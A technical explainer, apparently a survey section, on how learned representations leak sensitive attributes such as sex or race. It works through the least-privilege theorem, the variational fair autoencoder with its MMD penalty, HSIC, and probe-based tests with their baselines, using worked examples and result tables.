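Most labels are less certain than that. Stadler and colleagues assume that for every input x, every label has a probability above zero, a condition called strict positivity. They consider it realistic when annotators make mistakes or when the label is a matter of opinion, as with attractiveness. Because x does not determine the label, the encoder can at best output how probable each label is. These probabilities reveal something about x even to a person who knows the label, such as whether that label was surprising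 for that input. Under strict positivity, γ = 0 is possible only if z is independent of x, in which case z is useless.

The main theorem extends this to other values of γ. Utility is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which z improves the chance of guessing y, the same scale used for leakage. Under strict positivity, a representation with utility above γ always violates least privilege at tolerance γ. In other words, there is always some attribute for which z adds at least as much information, beyond what the label gives, as z adds about the label itself.

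The proof uses the fact that the worst-case leak depends on which inputs remain possible once the label y is known. Under strict positivity, every input remains possible, so knowing y beforehand does not reduce the worst-case leak. This leak is at least as large as the utility, because y is itself information about x that can be learned from z.

The theorem does not specify the attribute, which need not be one that a designer wants to protect. Suppose there are four equally common types of loan applicant, two of men and two of women. One male type and one female type repay 90% of the time, and the other two repay 10% of the time. Let z record only whether the applicant belongs to a type that repays 90% of the time. Knowing z raises the chance of guessing repayment correctly from 50% to 90%, a utility of 0.85. Yet z gives no information about sex, even when combined with the repayment outcome.

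The theorem still holds for this z, but the attribute that reaches the bound is one that nobody would think of protecting, the applicant's exact type combined with a random serial number. The type alone falls short of the bound, since someone who knows whether the loan was repaid can guess it 45% of the time without z and 50% of the time with it, a gain of only 0.15. Among people who repaid, each reliable type gets nine serial numbers and each unreliable type gets one, which makes 20 equally likely combinations of type and number. Among people who did not repay, the allocation is reversed. Seeing z then doubles the chance of guessing the combination, from 5% to 10%, for a gain of 1.

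Because the theorem is about relative gains, it also applies when the probabilities are very small. If the reliable types failed to repay only once in a million cases, and the unreliable types repaid just as rarely, the same construction would double the chance of a correct guess from one in two million to one in a million. Strict positivity and the theorem would still hold, but few people would call that gain a privacy problem.

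The theorem therefore rules out a useful representation that reveals "nothing else", but it does not show that a useful representation must reveal sex, race or any other particular attribute beyond what the label reveals. Stadler and colleagues suggest that limiting the set of attributes, for example to those an attacker could feasibly compute, might allow a better trade-off.

They also compared least privilege with local differential privacy, which adds randomness to z so that changing the input changes the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor. Any representation that satisfies local differential privacy also satisfies least privilege at the same tolerance, and the theorem imposes the same limit on utility for both, although some researchers had hoped that least privilege would reduce accuracy less.

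In experiments with ordinary attributes, Stadler and colleagues trained a network to predict each of 12 yes-or-no labels in LFWA+, a dataset of 13,143 images. One attacker guessed the other attributes from the true label alone. A second also had the network's last-layer representation and used a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. For every task, the representation improved the second attacker's guesses of at least one attribute more than it improved predictions of the task label. A network trained to recognise smiles helped most in guessing whether the person was white, and one trained to recognise oval faces revealed much about gender.

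These results go beyond the theorem, which guarantees only an artificial attribute. They also depend on the list of candidates, because trying up to 11 other attributes for each task gives a higher chance of finding one that leaks strongly than testing a single attribute chosen beforehand.

Next, Stadler and colleagues retrained each network to hide the attribute that had leaked most. That attribute then leaked less, but in every case the leakage of another attribute still exceeded the network's utility. They call this a "whack-a-mole" effect. The effect matters most for representations that leave the organisation, because the recipient can choose which attribute to look for after the designer has decided which to hide.

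Similar patterns appeared in a larger image network, in earlier layers, and in hospital discharge records from Texas. The researchers also trained an income model on the Adult dataset with a method meant to hide sensitive attributes, then tested whether it leaked age, education, race and sex. The attacker's gain exceeded the model's utility for two of these attributes and stayed below it for the other two.

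## The leak in the variational fair autoencoder and the penalty against it

Louizos and colleagues designed the variational fair autoencoder for datasets such as Adult, where the label y correlates with the sensitive attribute s. An autoencoder that ignores y may remove information about y along with information about s, so they included y in the model. Information about s could then leak into the representation through y, so they added a penalty to counter the leak.

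### Why the model needs the label

The basic version does not use labels. It assumes that z and s are independent, and training maximises the lower bound described earlier, with s supplied to both networks:

log p(x|s) ≥ E[log p(x|z,s)] − KL(q(z|x,s) ‖ p(z)).

Since y does not appear in this bound, z keeps information about the label only if it helps to rebuild x for a decoder that also receives s. Louizos and colleagues warn that when y and s correlate, the representation can be random or degenerate with respect to y. Suppose every man earned more than $50,000 and no woman did. If z were independent of sex, it would also be independent of income, and no classifier could predict income from it. The correlation in Adult is far too weak to force this outcome, but the decoder can still infer from s part of what separates high earners from low earners, so encoding that part in z improves the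 reconstruction less.

The full version has two layers. It assumes that the data arise as follows, where ~ means "drawn from":

y ~ p(y), z₂ ~ p(z₂), z₁ ~ p(z₁|y,z₂), x ~ p(x|z₁,s).

Here z₁ is the representation, called z so far, and z₂ captures how z₁ varies among people with the same label. The encoder works in the opposite direction, computing q(z₁|x,s) from the input, predicting the label from z₁ with q(y|z₁), and inferring z₂ from z₁ and the label with q(z₂|z₁,y). In the experiments, q(y|z₁) was a logistic regression, so training favoured a z₁ from which a linear classifier could predict the label.

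For a person whose label is known, training maximises

E[log p(x|z₁,s)] + E[log p(z₁|y,z₂) − log q(z₁|x,s)] − E[KL(q(z₂|z₁,y) ‖ p(z₂))] + α E[log q(y|z₁)].

The first term is still the reconstruction term. The middle two terms replace the basic version's single divergence and are high when the encoder's output is typical of people with label y. The last term, weighted by α, rewards correct predictions of y. Louizos and colleagues print it with a minus sign, which would reward wrong predictions, but *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder* (Botros and Tomczak, 2018) gives it with a plus sign. If a label is missing, the model uses its own prediction q(y|z₁).

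An earlier two-layer autoencoder by Kingma and colleagues trained its layers one after the other. Louizos and colleagues trained theirs together, because a first layer trained alone could lose the label in the way described above.

### How the leak follows from the equations

The two-layer model assumes that y, z₂ and s are independent of one another. Since z₁ depends only on y and z₂, it would then be independent of s. In real data y and s correlate, which allows s to leak into the aggregate posterior q(z₁|s). Louizos and colleagues pointed out this leak but did not derive it. The derivation below uses only their equations.

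Averaging over z₂ gives the distribution that the model expects for each label, p(z₁|y). Suppose training succeeds perfectly, so that the encoder's outputs for people with label y follow this distribution in both groups. The aggregate posterior for a group is then a mixture, weighted by how common each label is in that group:

q(z₁|s) = Σ p(y|s) p(z₁|y), summed over the labels y.

For two groups a and b with base rates p_a and p_b, subtracting one mixture from the other leaves

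q(z₁|a) − q(z₁|b) = (p_a − p_b) × [p(z₁|y=1) − p(z₁|y=0)].

This is the label term from the earlier decomposition. Even a model that fits its assumptions about z₁ exactly has the leak, so the leak is not a failure of training.

For example, let z₁ be a single number, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for high earners and −1 for low earners. With Adult's base rates of 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, the average z₁ is −0.38 for men and −0.77 for women. A classifier using z₁ would have an AUC of 0.92 for income, and by the formula given earlier, a probe would have an AUC of 0.58 for sex.

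In the basic version, the average divergence from the prior is at least I(z;s), so each bit that z reveals about s lowers the objective by at least one bit. In the two-layer version, the middle terms compare z₁ with what is typical for the person's own label. They impose a penalty of at least I(z₁;s|y), the within-label leak, but the objective does not penalize what z₁ reveals about s through y.

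The classifier term worsens the leak by rewarding a z₁ that separates the labels, and Louizos and colleagues note that q(y|z₁) might leak s for this reason. They kept α at 1 on the three datasets where y and s correlate, but set it to 200 on a set of face photographs where y and s do not correlate.

### Matching the groups

The remedy is to compare the groups' representations directly during training and penalise any difference. Louizos and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton and colleagues had developed to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. One computes a list of features ψ(z) for every person, averages the features within each group, and takes the squared distance between the two averages:

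MMD = ‖ average of ψ(z) in group 0 − average of ψ(z) in group 1 ‖².

If ψ(z) is just z (the linear kernel), the MMD depends only on the difference between the groups' means, as *KINDER* (2026) points out, so it can miss other differences between the groups. Louizos and colleagues identified a similar gap in the method of Zemel and colleagues, whose penalty compares only the groups' average probabilities for each prototype. That penalty could be zero even if one group's probabilities were all 0 or 1 and the other group's lay in between.

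Suppose half the people in group A have z = 0 and the other half have z = 1, while everyone in group B has z = 0.5. The mean is 0.5 in both groups, so a penalty on the difference in means is zero. Yet anyone who sees z can tell the group with certainty. Adding z² as a feature would make the penalty positive, because the mean of z² is 0.5 in group A and 0.25 in group B.

A kernel makes it possible to use infinitely many such features without computing them. Multiplying out the squared distance leaves only products ψ(z)·ψ(z′) for pairs of people, and a kernel k(z,z′) gives each product directly:

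MMD = average k within group 0 + average k within group 1 − 2 × average k between the groups.

The Gaussian kernel, k(z,z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²/γ), measures the similarity of two representations. It is 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width γ. With this kernel and unlimited data, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the example, with γ = 1, the average similarity is 0.684 within group A, 1 within group B and 0.779 between them. The MMD is 0.684 + 1 − 2 × 0.779 = 0.126, so the Gaussian kernel detects a difference between the groups even though their means are equal.

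The variational fair autoencoder is the two-layer model trained with this penalty:

objective = two-layer objective − β × MMD(z₁ in group 0, z₁ in group 1).

Louizos and colleagues multiplied the penalty by the number of people in each training batch to keep it on a scale similar to the rest of the objective, and chose the weight β using validation data. With more than two groups, they added up the MMD between each group and the whole population. Li, Swersky and Zemel had already used such a sum as a penalty on a hidden layer of an ordinary neural network in *Learning unbiased features* (2014). All three also helped design the variational fair autoencoder.

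Comparing every pair of people in a batch takes time, so Louizos and colleagues approximated the Gaussian kernel with D = 500 random features:

ψ(z) = √(2/D) cos(√(2/γ) zW + b).

The entries of the matrix W are random draws from a standard bell curve, and those of b are random numbers between 0 and 2π. Each feature is a wave along a random direction in the space of representations. If the average of every wave is the same in both groups, the distributions are nearly the same. (In the original paper, γ in this formula is the inverse of γ in the formula for the kernel. Here it is the same quantity in both.)

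The random features approximate the MMD fairly accurately, and Louizos and colleagues describe them as typically much faster than computing it exactly. However, 500 features require fewer multiplications only when a batch contains more than about 500 people, and their batches contained 100.

The penalty pushes z₁ toward marginal independence from the sensitive attribute. When base rates differ between groups, a z₁ that predicts the label can be independent only if it also differs between groups within labels, in a way that cancels the label term, as in the earlier example. The reconstruction and prediction terms work against the penalty, and β sets the balance between them.

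### Results where the label and the attribute correlate

Louizos and colleagues tested the model on three datasets that Zemel and colleagues had used: German (1,000 people with good or bad credit ratings), Adult (45,222 people in this version) and Health (147,473 patients, where the task was to predict whether they would spend time in hospital in the next year). They trained a logistic regression and a random forest as probes on z₁. They also measured "discrimination", the difference between the groups in the share of positive predictions, and a variant that uses average predicted probabilities.

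The paper is inconsistent about the sensitive attribute in Adult. The text names age for Adult and gender for German, but the caption of a plot of the Adult representations identifies the colours as males and females. Botros and Tomczak, who used the same data splits, name gender for Adult and age for German. They report that always guessing the larger group is right 67.0% of the time on Adult, which matches the share of men in that dataset. The attribute in Adult was therefore almost certainly sex, and the text probably has the two attributes swapped.

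On the Adult dataset, the method of Zemel and colleagues had the highest accuracy and the lowest discrimination, but the random forest could still recover s from its representation. Louizos and colleagues judged their own model the best at removing s while keeping most of the information about y. Adding the MMD penalty to their model considerably reduced discrimination.

The probe results supported the penalty most clearly on the Health dataset. Both probes could recover some of s from the model without the penalty, but only the random forest beat chance with it. The dataset provides little evidence about how much the penalty reduces accuracy, since only 15% of patients went to hospital and every classifier apparently predicted that nobody would.

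On German, the probes did no better than chance with any method. This is weak evidence, because both groups of authors measured probes by accuracy, and accuracy can miss a leak when one group is much larger. Botros and Tomczak give figures that show the problem. They trained the model of Louizos and colleagues with and without the penalty, and used a logistic regression as the probe:

| Dataset | Penalty | Accuracy for y | Accuracy for s | Always guessing the larger group | Gap in average prediction (points) |
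|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | 82.0% | 66.1% | 67.0% | 5.4 |
| Adult | MMD | 81.3% | 67.4% | 67.0% | 2.5 |
| German | None | 72.4% | 80.1% | 80.1% | 2.7 |
| German | MMD | 72.7% | 80.1% | 80.1% | 0.6 |

Without the penalty, the model leaked sex on Adult, although the probe missed this and did slightly worse than always guessing "man". The label classifier, which uses only z₁, gave one sex an average probability of a high income 5.4 points higher than the other, which would be impossible if z₁ had the same distribution for both sexes. The penalty more than halved this gap on Adult, where it also lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, and nearly eliminated it on German.

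The encoder gives a bell curve for each person. Louizos and colleagues made their predictions from a random draw from that curve instead of its centre, because they found that the extra noise helped with invariance. An organisation that passes on the centres may therefore leak more about the sensitive attribute than these experiments suggest.

### Results on nuisance variables

Two further experiments treated s as a nuisance variable. The Amazon dataset contains reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, and the task is to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Louizos and colleagues trained on labelled reviews from one category and unlabelled reviews from another, then tested on the second. They did this for all 12 ordered pairs of categories. The penalty was meant to keep the category out of the representation.

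The random forest identified the category 53% to 56% of the time and the logistic regression 56% to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, so little information about the category remained. The logistic regression did better on all 12 pairs, which suggests that the groups' means still differed slightly. A difference in means is the easiest kind for a penalty to detect. On 9 of the 12 pairs, the model predicted sentiment more accurately than a rival network with an adversarial penalty. Louizos and colleagues add that removing the category completely did not guarantee better predictions of sentiment.

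The other experiment used Extended Yale B, a set of photographs of 38 people lit from five directions. The label was the person's identity and s was the direction of the light. A random forest identified the lighting from the raw images with 95.2% accuracy, and a logistic regression with 96.1%. Their accuracy fell to 43.5% and 56.5% when they used the representation instead. Accuracy for identity rose from 78% to 84.6%. The paper describes the model as effectively removing s.

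Those figures are still well above chance, so the model made lighting harder to recognise but did not remove it. The training set contains one photograph of each of 38 people under each of five lighting directions, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The random forest was right more than twice as often. It kept about a third of the advantage over guessing that it had on raw images, and the logistic regression kept about half.

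Later methods came much closer to removing the lighting information on the same task. A method in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (2019) lowered the probe's accuracy to 40%. *Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance* (Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues, 2018) reached 24% with a network that splits the representation into two parts and never receives the lighting labels. *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning* (2019) reports 20%, which is chance level.

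| Method | Accuracy for lighting (chance: 20%) | Accuracy for identity |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images, linear probe | 96% | 78% |
| Ordinary network with MMD penalty (Li and colleagues) | Not reported | 82% |
| Variational fair autoencoder, linear probe | 57% | 85% |
| Variational fair autoencoder, random forest | 44% | 85% |
| *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* | 40% | 89% |
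| Jaiswal and colleagues | 24% | 95% |
| *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning*, kernel version | 20% | 86% |

The three later methods all recognised people better than the variational fair autoencoder did, so hiding the lighting did not require giving up accuracy. Small differences between rows mean little, because Li and colleagues reported their best result on the test set instead of choosing settings on separate data, and later researchers also worked without a validation set.

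This experiment also does not test the leak through the label. Every person appears once under each light in the training set, so identity and lighting are independent, and a representation can keep identity while discarding lighting completely. The lighting information that remained on Yale B must have come through the input, and the penalty failed to remove it even though the label was not correlated with lighting.

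### Why a small MMD can hide a large leak

*Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) points out that an MMD above zero gives no provable guarantee of fairness. In practice the MMD never reaches exactly zero, and how much a low value means depends on the kernel width, batch size and representation length. The calculations below follow from the formulas above, not from an experiment.

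In the earlier example of groups A and B, the MMD was 0.126 with γ = 1. With γ = 100, it drops to 0.00002, because a kernel that wide treats 0, 0.5 and 1 as almost the same value, even though a probe could still identify everyone's group. A very narrow kernel treats everyone as similar only to themselves, so the penalty is nearly the same whatever the encoder does and provides no useful gradient for training.

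The leak through the label is also small on the MMD's scale. If it is the only leak, the difference between the groups' average features is the base-rate gap times the difference between the two label classes. The MMD squares this:

MMD between groups = (base-rate gap)² × MMD between label classes.

On Adult, the squared gap is 0.039. In the example with bell curves centred on 1 and −1, a kernel with γ = 2 gives an MMD of 0.56 between high and low earners but only 0.022 between men and women.

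A batch of 100 people, with 67 men and 33 women, is not enough to measure such a small distance reliably. The formula counts each person's similarity to themselves, which inflates the average similarity within each group. In this example, that adds 0.023 to the MMD on average, as much as the leak itself. Much of the random error averages out over many batches, but the inflation does not. Training can reduce the inflation by bunching everyone's representations together, which destroys information without making the groups any more alike. Leaving out the comparisons of people with themselves removes this inflation. The resulting estimator is called a U-statistic, and *Causal Representation Learning with Optimal Compression under Complex Treatments* (2026) uses one.

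Longer representations make the problem worse. Louizos and colleagues used 50 numbers per person on Adult. Two random draws from a standard bell curve in 50 dimensions have an average squared distance of 100, and with γ = 2 their average similarity is about one in a trillion. The kernel must therefore be wider, and Botros and Tomczak set γ to twice the number of dimensions, which would be 100 here.

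But now suppose high and low earners differ in only one of the 50 numbers, by as much as in the example. The MMD between high and low earners drops from 0.56 to 0.028, and the MMD between men and women drops to 0.001, while a batch of 100 inflates the MMD by about 0.028. A probe with enough data could still find the one informative number and predict sex as well as before. Raising β does not help distinguish the leak from the noise, because it multiplies both.

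Experiments support some of these worries better than others. On Yale B, the choice of kernel mattered, at least between one that compares only means and one that compares more. Li and colleagues recognised 72% of people without a penalty, 78% with a linear kernel, which compares only means, and 82% with a Gaussian one. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) compared three kernels and several widths, and found that they made little difference to the method's results. None of the three was linear, so this doesn't contradict the Yale B result. A reasonable width is probably easy to find on tabular data, and the choice among non-linear kernels may matter little.

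Botros and Tomczak repeated their experiments with s recorded for only 5% of people, which left the MMD few examples to compare. On Adult, the MMD penalty reduced the gap in average prediction from 11.4 to 8.1 points, while a penalty based on mutual information reduced it to 5.6. The MMD penalty had removed a larger share of the gap when s was known for everyone, reducing it from 5.4 to 2.5 points. On German, the two penalties did about equally well, with gaps of 3.4 and 3.3 points. The gaps without a penalty were larger than in the earlier experiments partly because Botros and Tomczak had raised α from 1 to 20.

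Their alternative penalty measures I(z₁;s|x), which is how much the encoder's output depends on s once the input x is fixed. An encoder that does not use s incurs no penalty, even if it copies every proxy for s in x into z₁. The penalty can also discourage the encoder from using s to cancel out what the proxies reveal.

### Later versions and other kernel penalties

Botros and Tomczak also changed the model. Autoencoders with several layers often leave the deepest one unused, because its posterior collapses to the prior. They therefore let the encoder compute z₂ directly from x, and replaced the standard bell-curve prior on z₂ with a "VampPrior", a mixture of the posteriors that the encoder gives for a few artificial inputs learned during training. With the MMD penalty, the new design kept more information about the label than the original, but also slightly more of the difference between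 the groups. On Adult, accuracy in predicting income rose from 81.3% to 82.2%, and the gap between the groups' average predictions rose from 2.5 to 3.3 points. On German, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 74.4% and the gap from 0.6 to 1.6 points.

Other researchers kept the idea of a kernel penalty and changed the measure. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures the dependence between z and s directly, instead of comparing one group with another. It applies one kernel to z and another to s, and computes how strongly the features of z vary together with those of s. With suitable kernels, such as Gaussian ones, it is zero only if z and s are independent. The estimate from n people is

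HSIC = trace(K_z H K_s H) / (n − 1)²,

where K_z and K_s contain the similarities between all pairs of people and H subtracts the averages.

A single HSIC penalty covers any number of groups. *Causal Representation Learning with Optimal Compression under Complex Treatments* uses the MMD to compare groups of people who received different treatments, either in pairs or one against the rest, and uses HSIC to handle all the groups at once. HSIC also works for attributes such as age that are not divided into groups, because a kernel can compare two ages directly.

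For two groups, HSIC is closely related to the MMD. If s has a linear kernel and the groups make up shares π₀ and π₁ of the population, working through the definition gives

HSIC = 2 (π₀π₁)² × MMD.

For men and women in Adult, the factor is about 0.1. For a minority that makes up 1% of the population, it is 0.0002, so even a large difference between that minority and everyone else adds very little to a plain HSIC penalty. Shkabrii and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel for z and a linear one for s. They train with a normalised version of HSIC, which should reduce this effect.

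Kernel penalties are still common. *ReLU integral probability metric and its applications* (2025) lists MMD-B-Fair, a 2023 method by Deka and Sutherland, among the approaches that learn fair representations by minimising the MMD. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compares its own method with four widely used ones, including MMD and HSIC penalties.

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, used the method to estimate law students' underlying ability without encoding race, so that they could predict first-year grades fairly. An ordinary variational autoencoder compressed each student's record into a single number, and a "Fair VAE" did the same with an MMD penalty added. The decoder did not receive race as a separate input, so the Fair VAE relied almost entirely on the penalty to hide race.

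To see what the penalty achieved, one can look at a model that predicted grades from this number alone. The figures below are relative to a model without any fairness constraint, and the racial gap is the squared distance between the two groups' distributions of predictions. The researchers repeated the test on data about crime in US communities:

| Dataset | Autoencoder | Gap between groups | Prediction error |
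|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | Ordinary | 69% | 100.3% |
| Law school | With MMD penalty | 0.9% | 103.8% |
| Communities and crime | Ordinary | 35% | 134% |
| Communities and crime | With MMD penalty | 0.1% | 163% |

The penalty removed nearly all of the gap in both cases. Accuracy fell slightly for the law students and substantially for the crime data. A one-dimensional representation is the easiest case for the MMD, since a kernel of ordinary width can compare the groups well even in batches of 64. The training objective also had no term for predicting the label, whereas in the variational fair autoencoder such a term counteracts the penalty.

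## Measuring how much of the attribute leaks

A low training penalty is weak evidence that a representation z hides the sensitive attribute s, as the MMD calculations showed. Researchers therefore test finished representations with probes, which are models trained to predict s from z. The leakage this test can detect depends on the kind of probe and on the baseline its score is compared with.

### The test step by step

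The tester freezes the encoder, so that training the probe cannot change it, and computes z for people whose s is known. The tester trains a probe on some of these people, chooses its settings on others, and scores it on the rest. Data from this last group should not have been used to develop the encoder, the probe or any method used to remove s. The tester then compares the score with a baseline.

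Skipping the separate data can make a test meaningless. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, applied linear erasure to representations of celebrity photographs from four general-purpose image models. Linear erasure changes z so that no linear predictor can recover s better than a constant guess. They did this for 85 pairs of facial attributes, with one attribute as the label y and the other as s, and attacked the results in three ways:

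| Probe | People used for scoring | Average AUC for s |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Those used to fit the erasure | 0.50 |
| Linear | New people | 0.54–0.55 |
| Small neural network | New people | 0.86–0.90 |

The erasure method guarantees the score of 0.50 on the data used to fit it, so that score isn't evidence about people outside that data. He and colleagues also kept all photographs of each person on the same side of every split, because a probe could otherwise score well by recognising a face it had seen in training.

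### What the choice of probe hides

The last row of the table comes from the same representations as the second. A linear probe adds up the numbers in z with fixed weights, so it misses anything that depends on a particular combination of values or on a value being in a middle range. In the earlier example, where group A had z = 0 or z = 1 and group B had z = 0.5, a linear probe scores 0.5, while a decision tree with two splits identifies everyone's group.

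A linear probe is a useful measure of leakage if the recipient will only fit linear models, but it cannot show that the attribute is gone.

Another weak test reuses the adversary from training. Many methods train the encoder against an adversary, a probe that learns to predict the sensitive attribute while the encoder learns to defeat it. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, attacked three such methods on Adult, first with the kind of adversary used in training and then with a different attack. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

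| Method | Attack of the kind used in training | Different attack |
|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt-ARL | 50.0% | 85.2% |
| LAFTR | 72.1% | 84.6% |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 66.7% | 74.5% |

The new attacks were simple. For LAFTR, the researchers used a network with three hidden layers of 200 neurons each instead of one hidden layer of 8. For the other two methods, a preprocessing step was enough. MaxEnt-ARL had apparently hidden the attribute perfectly, but only from the adversary used in its training.

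Those methods date from 2018 to 2020, and the problem persists. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that a fresh logistic regression still recovered considerable information about the attributes from a model trained with an adversary. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026), researchers attacked networks that encode photographs for transmission over a noisy channel, then attacked the same networks again with a larger probe, ten times as much training and four learning rates. Against the first probe, MaxEnt-ARL leaked 1.2 percentage points less than a network without protection (55.2% against 56.4%). Against the second, it leaked only 0.1 points less.

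A larger probe is not always stronger. The score for the researchers' own method fell from 55.2% to 53.5% under the second attack, and they acknowledge that the larger probe can overfit when z contains little information about s. A careful tester therefore tries several probes and uses the one that performs best on validation data.

When an encoder adds noise, how much an attacker can recover also depends on how many copies of z they can get. *FairNVT* (2026) adds random noise to the part of an image representation that holds sensitive information. Probes with 3 or 10 hidden layers recovered more of the attribute than the standard probe. Averaging 5 or 50 noisy versions of the same person's representation also made the attribute easier to recover, because the noise partly cancels out. A test with one draw per person can understate the leak if a recipient can request the same person's representation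 repeatedly.

### What the score hides

Accuracy does not detect a leak that is too weak to change the best guess about the attribute, as with sex and income class in Adult. One remedy is to test on equal numbers from each group. Liu and colleagues did this for five racial categories, which made chance accuracy 20%, and reported the distance between the measured accuracy and 20% as the leak.

The AUC avoids the problem without balancing, but it averages over pairs of people. Suppose z contains a flag that is set for 1% of women and for no men. The flag reveals those women's sex with certainty, but the AUC is only 0.505. Mutual information is also an average, and here it is about 0.005 bits if men and women are equally common. Someone worried about a small exposed group also has to look at the probe's most confident predictions.

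A probe that outputs probabilities gives a lower bound on the leak in bits. The bound is H(s), the entropy of the sensitive attribute, minus the average of −log₂ p over people the probe was not trained on, where p is the probability it assigned to each person's true group. The actual leak, I(z;s), can be larger because the probe may make poor use of the representation z.

### Three baselines

Comparing a probe's AUC with the chance level of 0.5 tests whether the representation z and the sensitive attribute s are marginally independent. An AUC reliably above 0.5 shows that z contains information about s, but some of that information may come only from the correlation between s and the label y, and any accurate predictor of y would leak it too.

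The second baseline is what the true label alone gives. As explained earlier, for a yes-or-no label it depends only on the two groups' base rates, p_a and p_b:

label-only AUC = ½ + |p_a − p_b| / 2.

He and colleagues prove that if z satisfies label-conditional independence, no score computed from z can exceed this value, even if the attacker also knows y. If a probe scores above this baseline, there must therefore be a within-label leak; otherwise, there may or may not be one.

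An extreme case shows why. Let y and s be independent fair coin flips, and let z be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree:

| y | s | z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are equally common. Each value of z occurs equally often in both groups, so a probe that sees only z scores 0.5. The base rates are equal, so the label-only baseline is also 0.5. But anyone who knows both z and y can recover s without error, because s equals z when y = 0 and 1 − z when y = 1. The mutual information I(z;s) is therefore 0 bits, while I(z;s|y) is 1 bit.

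When base rates are unequal, a probe can score below the label-only baseline even though z leaks the attribute within labels. In the earlier example built from Adult's counts, z was independent of sex, so a probe scores 0.5, below the label-only baseline of 0.60. But among low earners, only women had z = 1, and within that class z alone gives an AUC of 0.61. He and colleagues found the same pattern in real chest X-rays after linear erasure. The attack scored 0.80, below the baseline of 0.89, but still reached 0.77 within diagnoses.

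The third baseline is chance among people who share a label. The tester computes the AUC separately in each label class and averages the results, weighting each class by its number of pairs with one person from each group. A score above 0.5 indicates a within-label leak, whatever the base rates. He and colleagues set the threshold for their photographs at 0.523 after measuring how well the attack scores by chance on shuffled data.

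The probe needs y as an input for this test, but in the exclusive-or case, adding y is not enough for a linear probe. A linear probe has to rank people by z in the same direction in both classes, so its AUC is 1 in one class and 0 in the other, which averages to 0.5. A separate probe for each class, or a nonlinear probe that receives y, detects the leak. For a similar reason, He et al. recommend reporting results for each class as well as the average.

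Giving the attacker the true label is realistic, because people who receive representations to train a classifier usually receive the labels too.

### Comparing labels with a model's outputs

The label-only baseline has been in use since at least 2018, when Wang, Zhao and colleagues asked in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* whether image classifiers reveal more about gender than their labels do. They used photographs of people from COCO, which has labels for objects, and imSitu, which has labels for actions. One attacker predicted the person's gender from the true labels, and another from the scores that a trained classifier gave to each label. Both saw equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right half the time.

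The researchers also removed images until each label occurred about equally often with men and women, and trained new classifiers on what was left:

| Photographs | Training data | Gender from true labels | Gender from the model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Original | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| COCO | Balanced | 53.2% | 63.2% |
| imSitu | Original | 68.3% | 76.9% |
| imSitu | Balanced | 54.0% | 74.8% |

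Balancing removed most of the leak from the labels but little from the imSitu classifier. Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled features cause the remaining leak. If children often appear in pictures of cooking, a classifier may use them to recognise cooking. Children also appear more often with women, so the classifier's scores then carry information about gender even if men and women cook equally often in the data. The input route described earlier would produce the same result.

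Their main measure, "bias amplification", uses a lower baseline. Because a classifier makes mistakes, they randomly flipped true labels until the labels were as inaccurate as the classifier, then had an attacker predict gender from the flipped labels. By this measure, amplification was about 10 points for COCO and 20 to 22 for imSitu, with or without balancing. This comparison is uneven because one attacker received graded scores and the other received only yes-or-no labels with errors. The unflipped labels in the table are a sounder baseline. If the scores revealed gender only through the true labels, the best guess from the scores could not be more accurate than the best guess from the labels, but it was in all four cases.

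Wang and colleagues varied the attacker's size and training data on the original COCO images and measured leakage between 68.5% and 71.0%, which they took as a sign that the measure is robust. Tokas (2024), in *DPA*, considers the measure too sensitive to the choice of attacker and proposes a replacement based on relative changes in predictability.

### An automated attack on eight methods

Researchers who propose a method for hiding s usually test it with a few probes they choose themselves. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) instead used software that automatically searches for the best classifier and its settings. They tested eight methods on six datasets, including Adult, German and COMPAS.

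For each method and dataset, the experiments used 15 random splits into training and test data, with 100 encoder settings tried on each. The encoder was then retrained with the best setting and 11 weights on fairness, from 0 (only prediction counts) to 1 (only fairness counts). This took about 225,000 model fits. The attack on the resulting representations took another 110,000, or roughly 14 for each representation.

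As the weight on fairness rose, the attack's performance approached chance for the variational fair autoencoder, another variational autoencoder and two networks whose neurons take only a few values. It stayed well above chance, at many or all weights, for an adversarial network, a normalizing flow, a network with an MMD penalty and a widely used implementation of the method of Zemel and colleagues. The encoders in these last four methods add no noise and do not round their outputs.

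Cerrato and colleagues had predicted this division from a theorem. If every layer maps different inputs to different outputs, the network loses no information, and I(z;s) equals I(x;s) in every layer. Training can then move men and women closer together in z but cannot merge them. The smooth activation functions that the paper emphasises don't guarantee distinct outputs, because a layer whose weights ignore a column merges people who differ only in that column. Exact merging is rare, however, with a finite table and ordinary weights. Adding noise or rounding z makes different people's representations coincide, so the theorem no longer applies.

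A probe measures how much information about s someone can extract from z, which may be less than the theorem shows z to contain. If s changes z only in the tenth decimal place, z still holds all the information in principle, but the difference may be useless to any classifier. The automated attack therefore matters more than the proof, because it recovered s with ordinary software.

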